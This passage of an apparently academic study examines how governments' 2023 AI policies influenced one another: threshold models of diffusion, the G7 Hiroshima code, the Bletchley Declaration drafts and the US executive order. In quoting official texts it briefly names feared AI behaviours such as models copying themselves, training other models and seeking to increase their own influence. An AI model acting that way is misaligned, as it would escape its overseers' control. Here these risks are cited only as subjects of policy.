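In this model, the effect of foreign influence depends on domestic conditions. Since C/p is always above zero, a government that sees no gain in a law will not pass it, however easily it can copy the text. In the example, easier copying makes a difference only to governments whose gain lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Those with a larger gain would have acted anyway. Their response is home-grown, meaning that they would have adopted it in much the same form without the influence of others. The effect of learning also depends on domestic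 politics. If the new law were so unpopular that Uj was only 3, foreign evidence that raised n to 0.6 would bring the law's value to 1.8, still below the value of doing nothing, which is 2.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real cabinet, so the model is mainly useful for distinguishing different kinds of influence. Multiplying payoff by effectiveness is also debatable because it implies that a policy with no effect is worth nothing, however popular it is. A government that mainly wants to be seen to act could gain a good deal from an ineffective policy, and some emulation probably happens for this reason.

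### From one decision to a cascade

When one country's law makes it easier for another to pass its own, each decision can lead to more. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such chains in general. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join after one other person has, one after two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, nobody joins the first rioter. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds differ only in that one person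 is slightly more cautious. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The example follows the rule r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

The same thing can happen with four governments. Suppose the first acts without waiting for any others, the second acts once one other has acted, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. All four then act in turn. But if the second government waited for two others instead of one, only the first would act.

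Such thresholds follow from Braun and Gilardi's rule if each foreign law lowers C for governments that have not yet acted. Suppose C starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.06 with each law passed elsewhere, and p is 0.5 for every government. The gain needed to act, C/p, is then 0.6 for the first government, 0.48 for the second, 0.36 for the third and 0.24 for the fourth. Governments with gains of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so all four act. If the second government's gain were 0.45, it would wait for two others, so only the first would act.

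Either outcome would mislead someone who compared the four governments as separate cases. If all four act, they all seem alarmed, but only one would have acted on its own. If only the first acts, a researcher will look for what the third and fourth lack, even though their gains and thresholds are the same as when all four act.

The basic model gives every government equal weight, which is unrealistic for AI. A law in a country with leading AI developers would presumably affect other governments more than a law in a country without them. Braun and Gilardi add that governments may respond through different mechanisms, and that learning may matter more early in a policy's spread and habit may matter more later. They could not work out in general which patterns would result, and recommended computer simulations.

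### How diffusion produces difference

The foreign actions discussed so far made imitation more attractive, but a foreign action can also make it less attractive. Suppose two identical governments are each choosing between passing a strict AI law and hosting an international summit. The law is worth 3 to whoever passes it first and 1 to whoever passes it second, because companies will already be following the first one. The summit is worth 2 to its first host and nothing to a second. If neither government knew the other's plans, both would pass the law. But if one passes it first and the other sees this, the second will host a summit. Their policies then differ because one government influenced the other, even though their domestic conditions are the same.

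Britain's choices in 2023 could fit this pattern. The EU had been working on a law for two years when Rishi Sunak announced his summit, and a second European rulebook might have brought Britain little influence. But a preference for light regulation would also explain those choices, so one would need evidence that British officials chose to host because no other government had taken that role.

A government may also do less because others are doing more. Gilardi cites research on US smoking bans that considered whether bans in many cities could relieve pressure on the state government to pass one. Similarly, a government might see no need to test advanced AI models because another is already testing them.

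Foreign events can also provoke resistance. When democratic movements succeed in one country, rulers elsewhere react to the example, sometimes by making early concessions and sometimes by cracking down. Gilardi reports that successful imitation is relatively rare.

Governments may also respond to a foreign policy only if it suits their own economy. According to one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues present, after the US reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, other countries with similarly free markets followed most closely, while the more coordinated economies of northern Europe did not. The American reform therefore helped cause a difference that would look purely domestic in a simple table. Influence may also produce both similarity and difference. Braun and Gilardi mention a simulation of how culture spreads, in which influence made neighbours more alike but split the world as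 a whole into distinct clusters.

Studies of diffusion can easily miss these effects. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) notes that most research looks at policies that many governments adopted. A researcher who starts from a list of adopters will not notice a government that saw the same policy and chose to do something else.

### A nuisance or a finding

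A researcher who wants to know whether expertise makes governments regulate AI would naturally try to remove foreign influence by controlling for what other countries did. The researcher would then treat any remaining relationship between expertise and regulation as the domestic effect. This approach at least stays focused on the original question.

Controlling for foreign influence works best if that influence adds a fixed amount to whatever a government would have done anyway. In Braun and Gilardi's model, the same foreign text leads one government to act but has no effect on a second that had already decided or a third that sees no gain. Because there is no single amount to subtract, they want researchers to model Galton's problem instead of merely controlling for it. They suspect that one well-known study found only weak signs of learning because it left out how learning interacts with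 domestic payoffs.

Researchers also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Simmons and colleagues treat independent decisions as the null hypothesis. Braun and Gilardi object that domestic causes usually operate alongside diffusion, so one does not exclude the other. This disagreement matters a great deal when comparing only four governments, because four outcomes could hardly overturn any null hypothesis, and whichever assumption a researcher starts with is likely to survive.

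Studies of diffusion can give unstable results while a policy is still spreading. Mallinson and Jansa cite an early analysis, co-written by Mallinson, which found that medical marijuana laws spread between American states with similar ideologies. The pattern disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa name AI policy in the American states as another case at an early stage, and the national responses of 2023 were at an even earlier one.

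Diffusion also cannot explain why the first government acts. In the four-government example, at least one government must have a threshold of zero, and the reason must come from its own situation or from an outside shock. Mutual influence alone therefore cannot account for what governments did in 2023.

Gilardi (2016) advises researchers to state whether they want to understand diffusion itself or use it to explain something else. Influence between governments is part of the answer to why they acted as they did in 2023, so controlling for it would remove some of what needs explaining. It looks more like interference to control for when the question is why they had previously neglected catastrophic risk, although governments that wait for one another can also prolong inaction. Either way, a researcher has to find out whether contact with other governments changed each government's decision.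 Qualitative diffusion researchers do this through process tracing, which tests a causal claim with evidence from inside one case, such as drafts, dates and testimony. Venezuela's law is an unusually easy case because its text still mentioned the Mexican legislature.

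## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process as jointly written policy

On 30 October 2023 the UK, the US and the EU issued the same AI policy, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They wrote it through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) in which the EU also takes part. China is not a member. Japan chaired the group that year and hosted its summit in Hiroshima, so the talks became known as the Hiroshima AI Process.

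The G7 Hiroshima AI Process is the plainest link between governments in 2023. Treating its code of conduct as three governments' separate reactions to ChatGPT counts one document three times. It is harder to say whether writing the code together changed what any of the three did at home, because that depends on who contributed what, and when.

### From April to December 2023

The G7's digital ministers discussed responsible AI on 29 and 30 April. At the Hiroshima summit on 19 May, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI.

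Twelve days later, American and European officials met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, a regular US-EU forum. Its work on AI had until then been technical, mostly on shared definitions and measurements. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the Politico journalist Mark Scott, who was there. Scott said ChatGPT had changed the discussion, because officials now wanted to do something about generative AI, or at least look as if they were. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's digital chief, told him that over lunch she had handed the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a two-page note the Commission had written on a voluntary code of conduct. The plan was to agree on a transatlantic code and present it to the G7 in the autumn.

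Both sides promoted the idea publicly that day. Vestager promised a draft "within the next weeks", according to Reuters' *EU's Vestager sees draft code of conduct on AI within weeks* (2023). The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke of voluntary codes "open to all like-minded countries", as NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported. Yet the AI section of the joint statement published by the White House (2023) does not mention a code. It says only that the two sides would pay special attention to generative AI in their existing work on measuring risk, and that this would complement the Hiroshima process. A possible reason is that, by Scott's account, officials had inserted the code at the last minute and nobody knew whether the Commerce Department and the White House would accept it.

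The next list of measures came from Washington on 21 July, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. The White House had by then consulted 20 governments about the commitments, including all six of the other G7 countries, as well as India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. The 20 did not include China or the EU as a body, though they did include France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

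It is unclear how much the consultation mattered. In July the White House said it had consulted these governments "on" the commitments, which could mean that American diplomats only briefed them. Eight more companies signed up on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the same 20 governments but says it consulted them "in developing these commitments", which suggests they had a chance to change the text. Neither fact sheet mentions any request from a foreign government. The other six G7 countries had at least heard about the American commitments before the G7 published its own draft.

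Over the summer the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiled a report on the risks that G7 members considered most pressing. On 7 September the G7 (2023) digital ministers published ten draft principles for AI developers. The final agreement came while the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, was on a trip to coordinate AI policy with the US, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). On 30 October the leaders released eleven principles and a code of conduct, which turns each principle into a more detailed action. Biden signed his executive order the same day. On 1 December G7 ministers endorsed a wider policy framework that included the code. Eight days later EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act.

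### What the G7 kept, added and weakened

All eight of the American commitments have a counterpart in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

| Subject | US company commitments, July | G7 draft principles, September | G7 code, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for risks | Before release | Before deployment | Action 1: throughout development and use |
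| Finding weaknesses after release | Outsiders can report vulnerabilities | Yes | Action 2: adds incidents and patterns of misuse |
| Public reports on what systems can and cannot do | Yes | Yes | Action 3 |
| Sharing information on risks | Yes | Yes | Action 4: adds reporting of incidents |
| Policies for managing risk | No | Yes | Action 5 |
| Security | Mainly for model weights | Yes | Action 6: adds physical security |
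| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Action 7 |
| Research on risks | Societal risks | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Action 8: societal, safety and security risks |
| Using AI for major world problems | Yes | Yes | Action 9 |
| International technical standards | No | Yes | Action 10 |
| Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | Privacy only, as a research topic | Left for further discussion | Action 11 |

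The shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than the shared subject matter, which proves little because most people asked to list precautions for powerful AI would include testing and security. In July the companies promised public reports on their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". The September draft and the code ask for the same thing, with "domains" in place of "areas". Both the American commitments and the code refer to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to information about attempts to circumvent safeguards. Both also include a promise to use AI on great challenges such as climate change, which is not a precaution and which a committee starting from scratch would not obviously have put in a safety code.

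The G7 added three subjects. Two of them, risk management policies and technical standards, were already in the September draft. The third, data and intellectual property, was not, although the ministers had said that they would keep considering it. Any member could have pressed for this addition, because the OECD's summer report had found that privacy and intellectual property were concerns across the G7. The EU's strict data protection law is therefore not enough to show that the addition came from the EU.

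The phrase "placing on the market" is a clearer trace of European drafting. EU law uses it for putting a product up for sale, and the Commission uses almost the same words to explain which systems the AI Act covers. The phrase or a close variant appears in the September draft and in the code, but not in the White House fact sheets. The text therefore seems to contain both American and European material, as one would expect from a joint negotiation.

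The G7 code kept all the subjects of the American commitments but loosened some of the promises. Named companies made the July commitments, whereas the code only calls on organisations to act and had no signatories when the leaders published it. The companies had also agreed that model weights should be released only when intended and after considering the security risks. The code says that security measures "may include" securing the weights, and elsewhere asks developers to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release.

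The code's most alarming language is in its action on testing. Developers should pay attention to whether their systems could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, help people carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves, or train other models. They should also consider events that might set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. The list combines this catastrophic-risk framing with bias, privacy and disinformation, the concerns that had dominated AI policy before 2023.

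The White House fact sheet names only biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of serious risks, but it is a summary, so its shorter list is not evidence that the G7 came up with the other risks. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's commentary, gives a fuller version of the commitment, which also mentions misuse and national security and allows for "other safety areas".

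A researcher who searched official documents from autumn 2023 for catastrophic-risk framing would find it in texts endorsed by the UK, the US and the EU, but some of these results would be the same paragraph counted once for each of them.

### Two accounts of where the code came from

The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says that the Commission first announced in Luleå that it intended to work on a code, and then developed the text with its G7 partners. It also describes the result as "reflecting EU values".

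American officials give a different account. On 15 November 2023 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that the code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments" (*U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024). Six months later the US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) went a little further, saying that the US had "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7.

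Both accounts come from interested parties. Fick was telling senators why American leadership in technology diplomacy mattered, and the Commission was presenting an international agreement to a European audience. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, agrees with the American account. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the July commitments and extending them beyond the US. Inflection had an interest too, since a company that has accepted restrictions would usually like its foreign rivals to accept them.

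The two accounts are compatible if the Europeans supplied the plan for a voluntary code that would go to the G7 and the Americans supplied most of its contents. The dates fit, because the European note came seven weeks before the American commitments and the G7 draft came seven weeks after them. The shared wording also supports the American claim about the contents.

The contents of the two-page note could change this picture. If it already listed testing, watermarking and public reporting, the Americans may have taken some of their July commitments from Brussels, and those commitments would then have returned to Europe through the G7 code in American wording. If it only proposed that there be a code, the American account stands. Scott said a few days after the meeting that it was not yet clear what the code would mean. The EU's absence from the list of consulted governments does not rule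 out its influence, because the Trade and Technology Council gave the EU and the US a separate channel.

Both accounts also leave out the contributions of Japan and the companies. Japan's G7 process was already under way when Vestager handed over the note, and the statement from Luleå refers to it. WilmerHale points out that many AI developers were already testing their systems with simulated attacks, so part of what looks like one government borrowing from another may be several governments writing down existing industry practice. In that case, American and European officials would have drawn on the same source and influenced each other less than the similarity between their texts suggests.

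### Permission to differ

The code states that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out its actions. The September draft was more specific and allowed anything from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments, or a combination. The EU and the US were using those instruments at the time.

This clause complicates the argument that policy differences between governments reveal their separate circumstances. By the end of 2023 the EU had agreed on a binding law, while the US had company promises and an executive order. Yet the two had agreed on much of what developers ought to do, and that each would pursue it in its own way. A table comparing only their domestic measures would make it look as if they had reached different conclusions about AI.

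The clause more likely resulted from existing differences than caused them, since neither side could have signed a text that required it to give up its own approach. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the Hiroshima summit, and Scott thought in June 2023 that Congress would pass no AI legislation before 2024. The choice between a law and a set of promises is therefore still some evidence about domestic institutions.

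For this reason, it helps to separate the content of a government's response from its legal form. The EU, the UK and the US remain at least partly separate cases in form but are much closer to a single case in content. If a researcher treated the G7 code as a single decision, a comparison of what the four governments wanted from developers would shrink to two cases, the G7 and China.

Governments that sign a joint text do not necessarily want it equally. A negotiated list includes what everyone could accept, and some members may have cared a great deal about self-copying models while others cared mainly about copyright. This limits what the text can show about any one government. Britain's signature, for example, shows that it could accept the list, but gives little evidence of which items it would have chosen alone.

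A joint text also does not show that the talks changed policy at home. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compare the code with G7 members' own AI rules and find that it builds on existing policies and aligns closely with them. The influence may therefore have run mainly from national policy to the G7. This was clearly so for the American commitments, which the companies made seven weeks before the first G7 draft. They count as a home-grown response at least in relation to the code, though the note from Luleå may have influenced them.

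The EU's case is more ambiguous. Every duty that its December deal places on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models has a counterpart in the code the EU had approved six weeks earlier. But the European Parliament had already added provisions on general-purpose systems in June. Finding out whether the G7 talks affected the final version would require comparing the drafts from before and after October. The Commission says only that the code is consistent with the AI Act and complements it.

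China's government published its draft rules more than two weeks before the G7 ministers first met, and it had no part in writing the code. Of the four governments, it is the best candidate for an independent case, at least for the Hiroshima process. As a rival, however, China may have given the G7 countries a reason to work together. Fick warned the senators that when the US pulls back, its adversaries "fill that void", and Scott thought that competition with China lay behind much of the cooperation at Luleå.

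### The compute thresholds

Biden's executive order and the AI Act both single out powerful models by the number of operations used to train them. This is the most specific similarity between the American and European rules, and it did not come through the code, which applies to "the most advanced AI systems" and gives no number. The ministers' September statement and the AI section of the Luleå statement contain no threshold either.

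The circumstances are consistent with borrowing. The EU's negotiators reached their deal less than six weeks after Biden signed the order, which was public. While they were still negotiating, Fick said in written testimony that the State Department was working to "internationalize different elements" of the order. That is a stated intention to spread American policy, but Fick did not say which elements or mention thresholds.

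The details are less consistent with borrowing. The American threshold was ten times the European one and served a different purpose: it determined which developers had to report to the government, while the EU's determines which models need extra testing and security. Borrowing is still possible, since a government can adopt another's measure and set its own threshold. Both governments could also have taken the measure from the same researchers.

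The joint texts of 2023 therefore document only a similarity, not any borrowing of the threshold. An EU draft from before 30 October that included a compute threshold would be strong evidence that the Europeans did not take it from the order, while a negotiator's memo citing the order would be strong evidence that they did.

### How far the process has spread

In December 2023 the G7 ministers planned to seek support for the code from more governments and to develop a way of monitoring whether companies followed it. Both efforts have made progress, but both remain entirely voluntary.

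The monitoring consists of public reports in which developers describe how they carry out the code's actions. The OECD designed the reporting system at the G7's request and opened it in February 2025. Seventeen organisations published the first reports that April, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. They included four of the seven companies that had made commitments to the White House in July 2023 (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached 25.

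Governments have joined in larger numbers. In May 2024 the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began with 49 countries and regions, Newsday reported. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, with Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt among the newest, according to the Japanese communications ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number at 66 in March 2026, when the group met in Tokyo.

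The ministry describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the process, and a government can join without passing a law or testing a model. The group's plan for 2026 consists of voluntary activities such as workshops on the reporting system. Membership suggests that a government wants to be associated with the code, perhaps because respected governments already are. It is very weak evidence that the government independently became worried about advanced AI. Adding the 66 members to a comparison would therefore add hardly any independent cases, even though their joining would look like the rapid spread of a policy on a graph.

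G7 leaders have lately paid the Hiroshima process less attention. The OECD's reporting system was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the texts from the leaders' summit in France the following month did not mention the process, even though executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined the leaders for lunch.

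## Bletchley invitations and US–UK coordination

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 released its code, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, another joint text on advanced AI. The list of endorsers suggests more worldwide concern than anything the G7 produced, since it includes China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It also partly reflects British decisions, because the British government chose the subject, invited the guests and circulated the draft.

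### What the host decided

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. On 10 August, Sunak named Jonathan Black and Matthew Clifford as his representatives to organise it. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the government had not yet settled the date or the guest list.

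On 4 September officials published five objectives for the summit. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain had therefore stated the agreement it wanted eight weeks before the summit began.

The same governments might have agreed to a different text under a different host. The British chair reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that some suggested AI's wider effects on society were an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. A summit on AI and jobs might have attracted as many signatures, and a researcher counting them would have concluded that jobs were governments' main worry about AI in 2023.

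The guest list causes a similar problem. If a researcher found that the signatories had more AI companies and closer ties to Britain than the roughly 165 countries that did not sign, the difference would mostly reflect how British officials chose their guests. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), so its absence from the original list is poor evidence that it disagreed with the text.

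Many signatories were also linked to one another before they arrived. All seven G7 countries and the EU had just endorsed the Hiroshima code. Six signatories were EU member states, which the EU also represented. At least eleven of the 28 countries, including Britain, were among the 20 that the White House had consulted about its company commitments in July. The number of independent decisions behind the 29 endorsements is unknown but must be well below 29.

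### What a signature shows

The declaration was easy to sign because it committed nobody to a law, a budget or a deadline, and like the G7 code it allowed national approaches to differ. Clifford had said before the summit, "We're not making treaties," according to TechHQ's *To summit up*.

A simple calculation shows how little such a signature can reveal. Suppose that 30% of the invited governments were seriously worried about catastrophic AI risk. A worried government signs with a probability of 0.95. An unworried one signs with a probability of 0.85, because the text is harmless and refusing would be awkward. The probability that a government which signed was worried is then

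(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.32

The signature raises the estimated chance that the government is worried from 30% to 32%. Paying for a team to test AI models would be stronger evidence. If 40% of worried governments and 10% of unworried ones would do it, the same calculation gives 63%. These numbers are invented, but real signatures may be even weaker evidence. Every government that attended also signed, so a signature adds nothing to the fact of attendance. A refusal to sign would have been informative, as would a list of governments that declined the invitation.

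The changes governments made to the text are more revealing. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a British draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to finish by 25 October. The final version is milder in several places.

| Subject | British draft | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and responsible AI | What AI "must" be | What AI "should" be |
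| Where catastrophic harm could come from | The "most dangerous capabilities" of these models | Their "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers with a special responsibility | Those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Those with "potentially harmful" systems |
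| Measuring risk | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The draft shows what British officials wanted before they had to satisfy other governments. It described machines seeking influence over people, which the final text left out. It is unclear who objected. The final text kept the word "catastrophic", so every government at the summit, including China's, could at least tolerate it.

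Milligan and Deutsch also report, from documents accompanying the draft, that the European Commission was pushing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. It wanted the agreed approach to match its own AI legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and loss of control. These requests show the Commission's own priorities, which the EU's signature does not.

A government's signature also may not show how far it was willing to go. Some participants suggested requiring developers to prove certain models safe before release, or having governments test models early in training. The UK government recorded these ideas in its summary without naming who proposed them, and left them for later summits.

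### Contact between London and Washington

Biden and Sunak discussed AI at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023 and again at the White House on 8 June. At their joint press conference, Sunak said they had agreed to work together on AI safety, "including multilaterally", and both wanted to discuss safeguards with other countries. The White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), shows that Biden was less enthusiastic. In his opening remarks, he mentioned AI only alongside semiconductors and quantum computing, and did not mention the summit that Sunak had announced the day before.

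ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that, beyond hosting the summit, Sunak wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role. British hopes included a global AI regulator based in the UK and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Either would have led other governments to come to Britain for expertise.

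The US decided to set up its own institute instead. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI safety institute. Six days later Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in the UK for the summit, announced an American one with the same name. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it in the Department of Commerce. The American decision meant that Britain would be one of at least two centres. It did not necessarily defeat a British plan, since Britain had presumably given up on a single shared centre by the time it announced a national institute.

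The two governments then connected their institutes. At the summit they signed bilateral agreements on AI safety, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), and the companies that promised to let the British institute test their models also agreed to work with its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding for close collaboration between the institutes, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

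The British and American governments were in steady contact for ten months, first through their leaders and then through technical staff, so their responses did not develop in isolation. This contact does not show that either government changed a particular policy because of the other. The best place to look for such a change is the American executive order.

### Did the summit hasten the American order?

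Biden signed the order on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, and several observers thought the summit was the reason. A guest at a Washington event told VentureBeat (*White House AI executive order said to be 100 pages*) that the date was no coincidence. Linklaters' *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety* called the order the most striking example of the momentum around the summit. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that the summit had "spurred other jurisdictions toward faster and potentially more comprehensive action", and gave the order as his first example.

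Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar attended the summit's closed final session, but he was not a neutral observer, because he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that had advised the British government on the summit. His account also contains at least one error. He wrote that China had signed a joint commitment to test models before release, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which contains that commitment, does not list China as a participant.

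Work on the order had begun months earlier. The White House said on 21 July that it was developing one, and in late September Biden promised executive action "this fall". Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before anyone drafted the order, including two cabinet meetings and two meetings of Biden's scientific advisers. In June Biden told civil society groups in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He thought the government had reacted too late to social media, and he told his staff that they could not move at a "normal government pace" on AI.

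The White House announced its work on the order before Britain had fixed the summit's date, so the date cannot have been the original reason for the order. But this does not quite prove that the order was independent of the summit. Sunak had announced the summit six weeks before the White House announcement, and the Americans knew they would have to bring something to a meeting on AI safety in the autumn.

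The last days before the signing are the best evidence that officials were working to a deadline. The White House sent out invitations for the event on Tuesday 24 October, before the text was final, according to a Washington Post report carried by News India Times as *White House to unveil sweeping AI executive order next week*. Biden met his aides to review and finalise the order on Thursday, and signed it on Monday. Four people familiar with the plans told the Post that the administration intended to release the order two days before the summit.

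The G7 published its code on the day Biden signed the order, and he mentioned the code in his signing speech. The evidence fits a deadline set by the summit, by the G7, or by a wish to have the order ready before both.

Biden's September promise also limits how much the summit can have affected the order's timing. If he would otherwise have kept his promise at the last possible moment, he would have signed by about 21 December, 52 days after he actually did, so the summit can have brought the order forward by at most seven and a half weeks. That difference would matter to officials rushing to finish the text, but it has very little bearing on why the US acted in 2023 and not in 2018. It could matter more in a comparison of which government reacted fastest to ChatGPT, because a few weeks could change the ranking.

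### Influence on the order's content

The summit could have affected when the order was issued without affecting its content. Much of that content has a clear domestic origin. The order built on the companies' voluntary commitments, and its sections on discrimination and workers, which were not central subjects on the British agenda, reflect pressure from American civil rights and labour groups.

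The order's rules on powerful models are closer to what Britain wanted to discuss, but their origin is less clear. On 20 October, *Foreshadowing Biden's AI Executive Order?* (2023), from another law firm, Mintz, reported that unnamed people familiar with the drafting expected the order to rely on voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems. Ten days later, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their training and test results. This could mean that officials added the reporting rules late, but Mintz's sources may simply not have known about them. Even if officials did add them late, the idea need not have come from Britain. Cuéllar points out that a recent Carnegie article had recommended making companies disclose their training runs.

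Settling whether Britain influenced the order's reporting rules would require dated drafts of the order. If the rules were already in a draft from August, before Britain had published its objectives, British influence would be unlikely. If they first appeared after British officials circulated their draft in mid-October, influence would be plausible but still unproven.

The EU may have influenced Biden's order in the opposite direction. Mintz describes a State Department letter, revealed by Bloomberg on 6 October, that warned the AI Act could discourage investment and suggested line-by-line changes. American officials had sent Brussels another critical document a year earlier, so they knew the European approach well and objected to parts of it. Mintz expected Biden's order to differ from the AI Act for that reason and because a president has limited powers. American and European policies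 do differ as a result, but the two governments did not develop them independently.

American officials also wanted to influence other governments. At the signing, Harris said the administration intended its domestic actions to "serve as a model for international action", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*. Biden added that foreign leaders kept asking him whether the US would lead on AI. These remarks suggest a motive for signing before the summit, since a government hoping to be a model there would need to publish its policy first. They do not show that any other government followed. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* quotes a consultant at Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, who predicted that the order's principles and tactics "could spill over globally".

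On the available evidence, the US would very probably have issued an AI order in 2023 without the summit, and most of the order's content appears to have originated domestically. The summit probably helped determine the order's date. It is unclear whether the summit affected the rules on the most powerful models.

### China's invitation and its own initiative

China took no part in the Hiroshima process, but at Bletchley it signed the same declaration as the US. Whether signing makes China a less independent case depends on how it came to attend and what it did there.

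Britain's invitation to China was controversial. Japan, the US and the EU reportedly resisted it, though the evidence is thin because it comes from a short summary of a press report (Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*). Former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued in September that Britain could not protect its public while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) described the invitation as consistent with Britain's new foreign policy, which left room for constructive relations with China.

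Some experts had argued for inviting China because they expected the invitation to influence it. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, collected such views. One argument was that China would be more likely to adopt global frameworks if it could see itself as their co-creator. Another was that Chinese policy was still flexible but might soon lose some of that "plasticity". If these experts were right, China's policy after the summit does not reliably show what China would have done on its own.

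Britain also limited China's participation. On the first day, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed the statement on testing frontier models. China was not among them, and Britain declined to explain China's absence from the senior meeting. Chinese officials nevertheless said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023).

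The published lists show China accepting the general declaration but not the commitment to testing. There is no evidence that anyone asked China to make that commitment, so its absence from the second list does not show that it refused. The testing statement refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests", which seems to describe who was invited rather than a condition that China rejected. The difference between China and the US on the lists could therefore result from the host's choices rather than from either country's views on testing.

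Wu's speech is better evidence of China's position than its signature on the Bletchley Declaration. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reports that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an American defence analyst, thought the second remark referred to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington had tightened on 17 October. Drexel thought Chinese officials might be truly worried about advanced AI, but might also be joining safety discussions to gain time for their own developers. China would have signed with either motive, so its signature doesn't show which it had.

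China had published its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, about two weeks before the summit.

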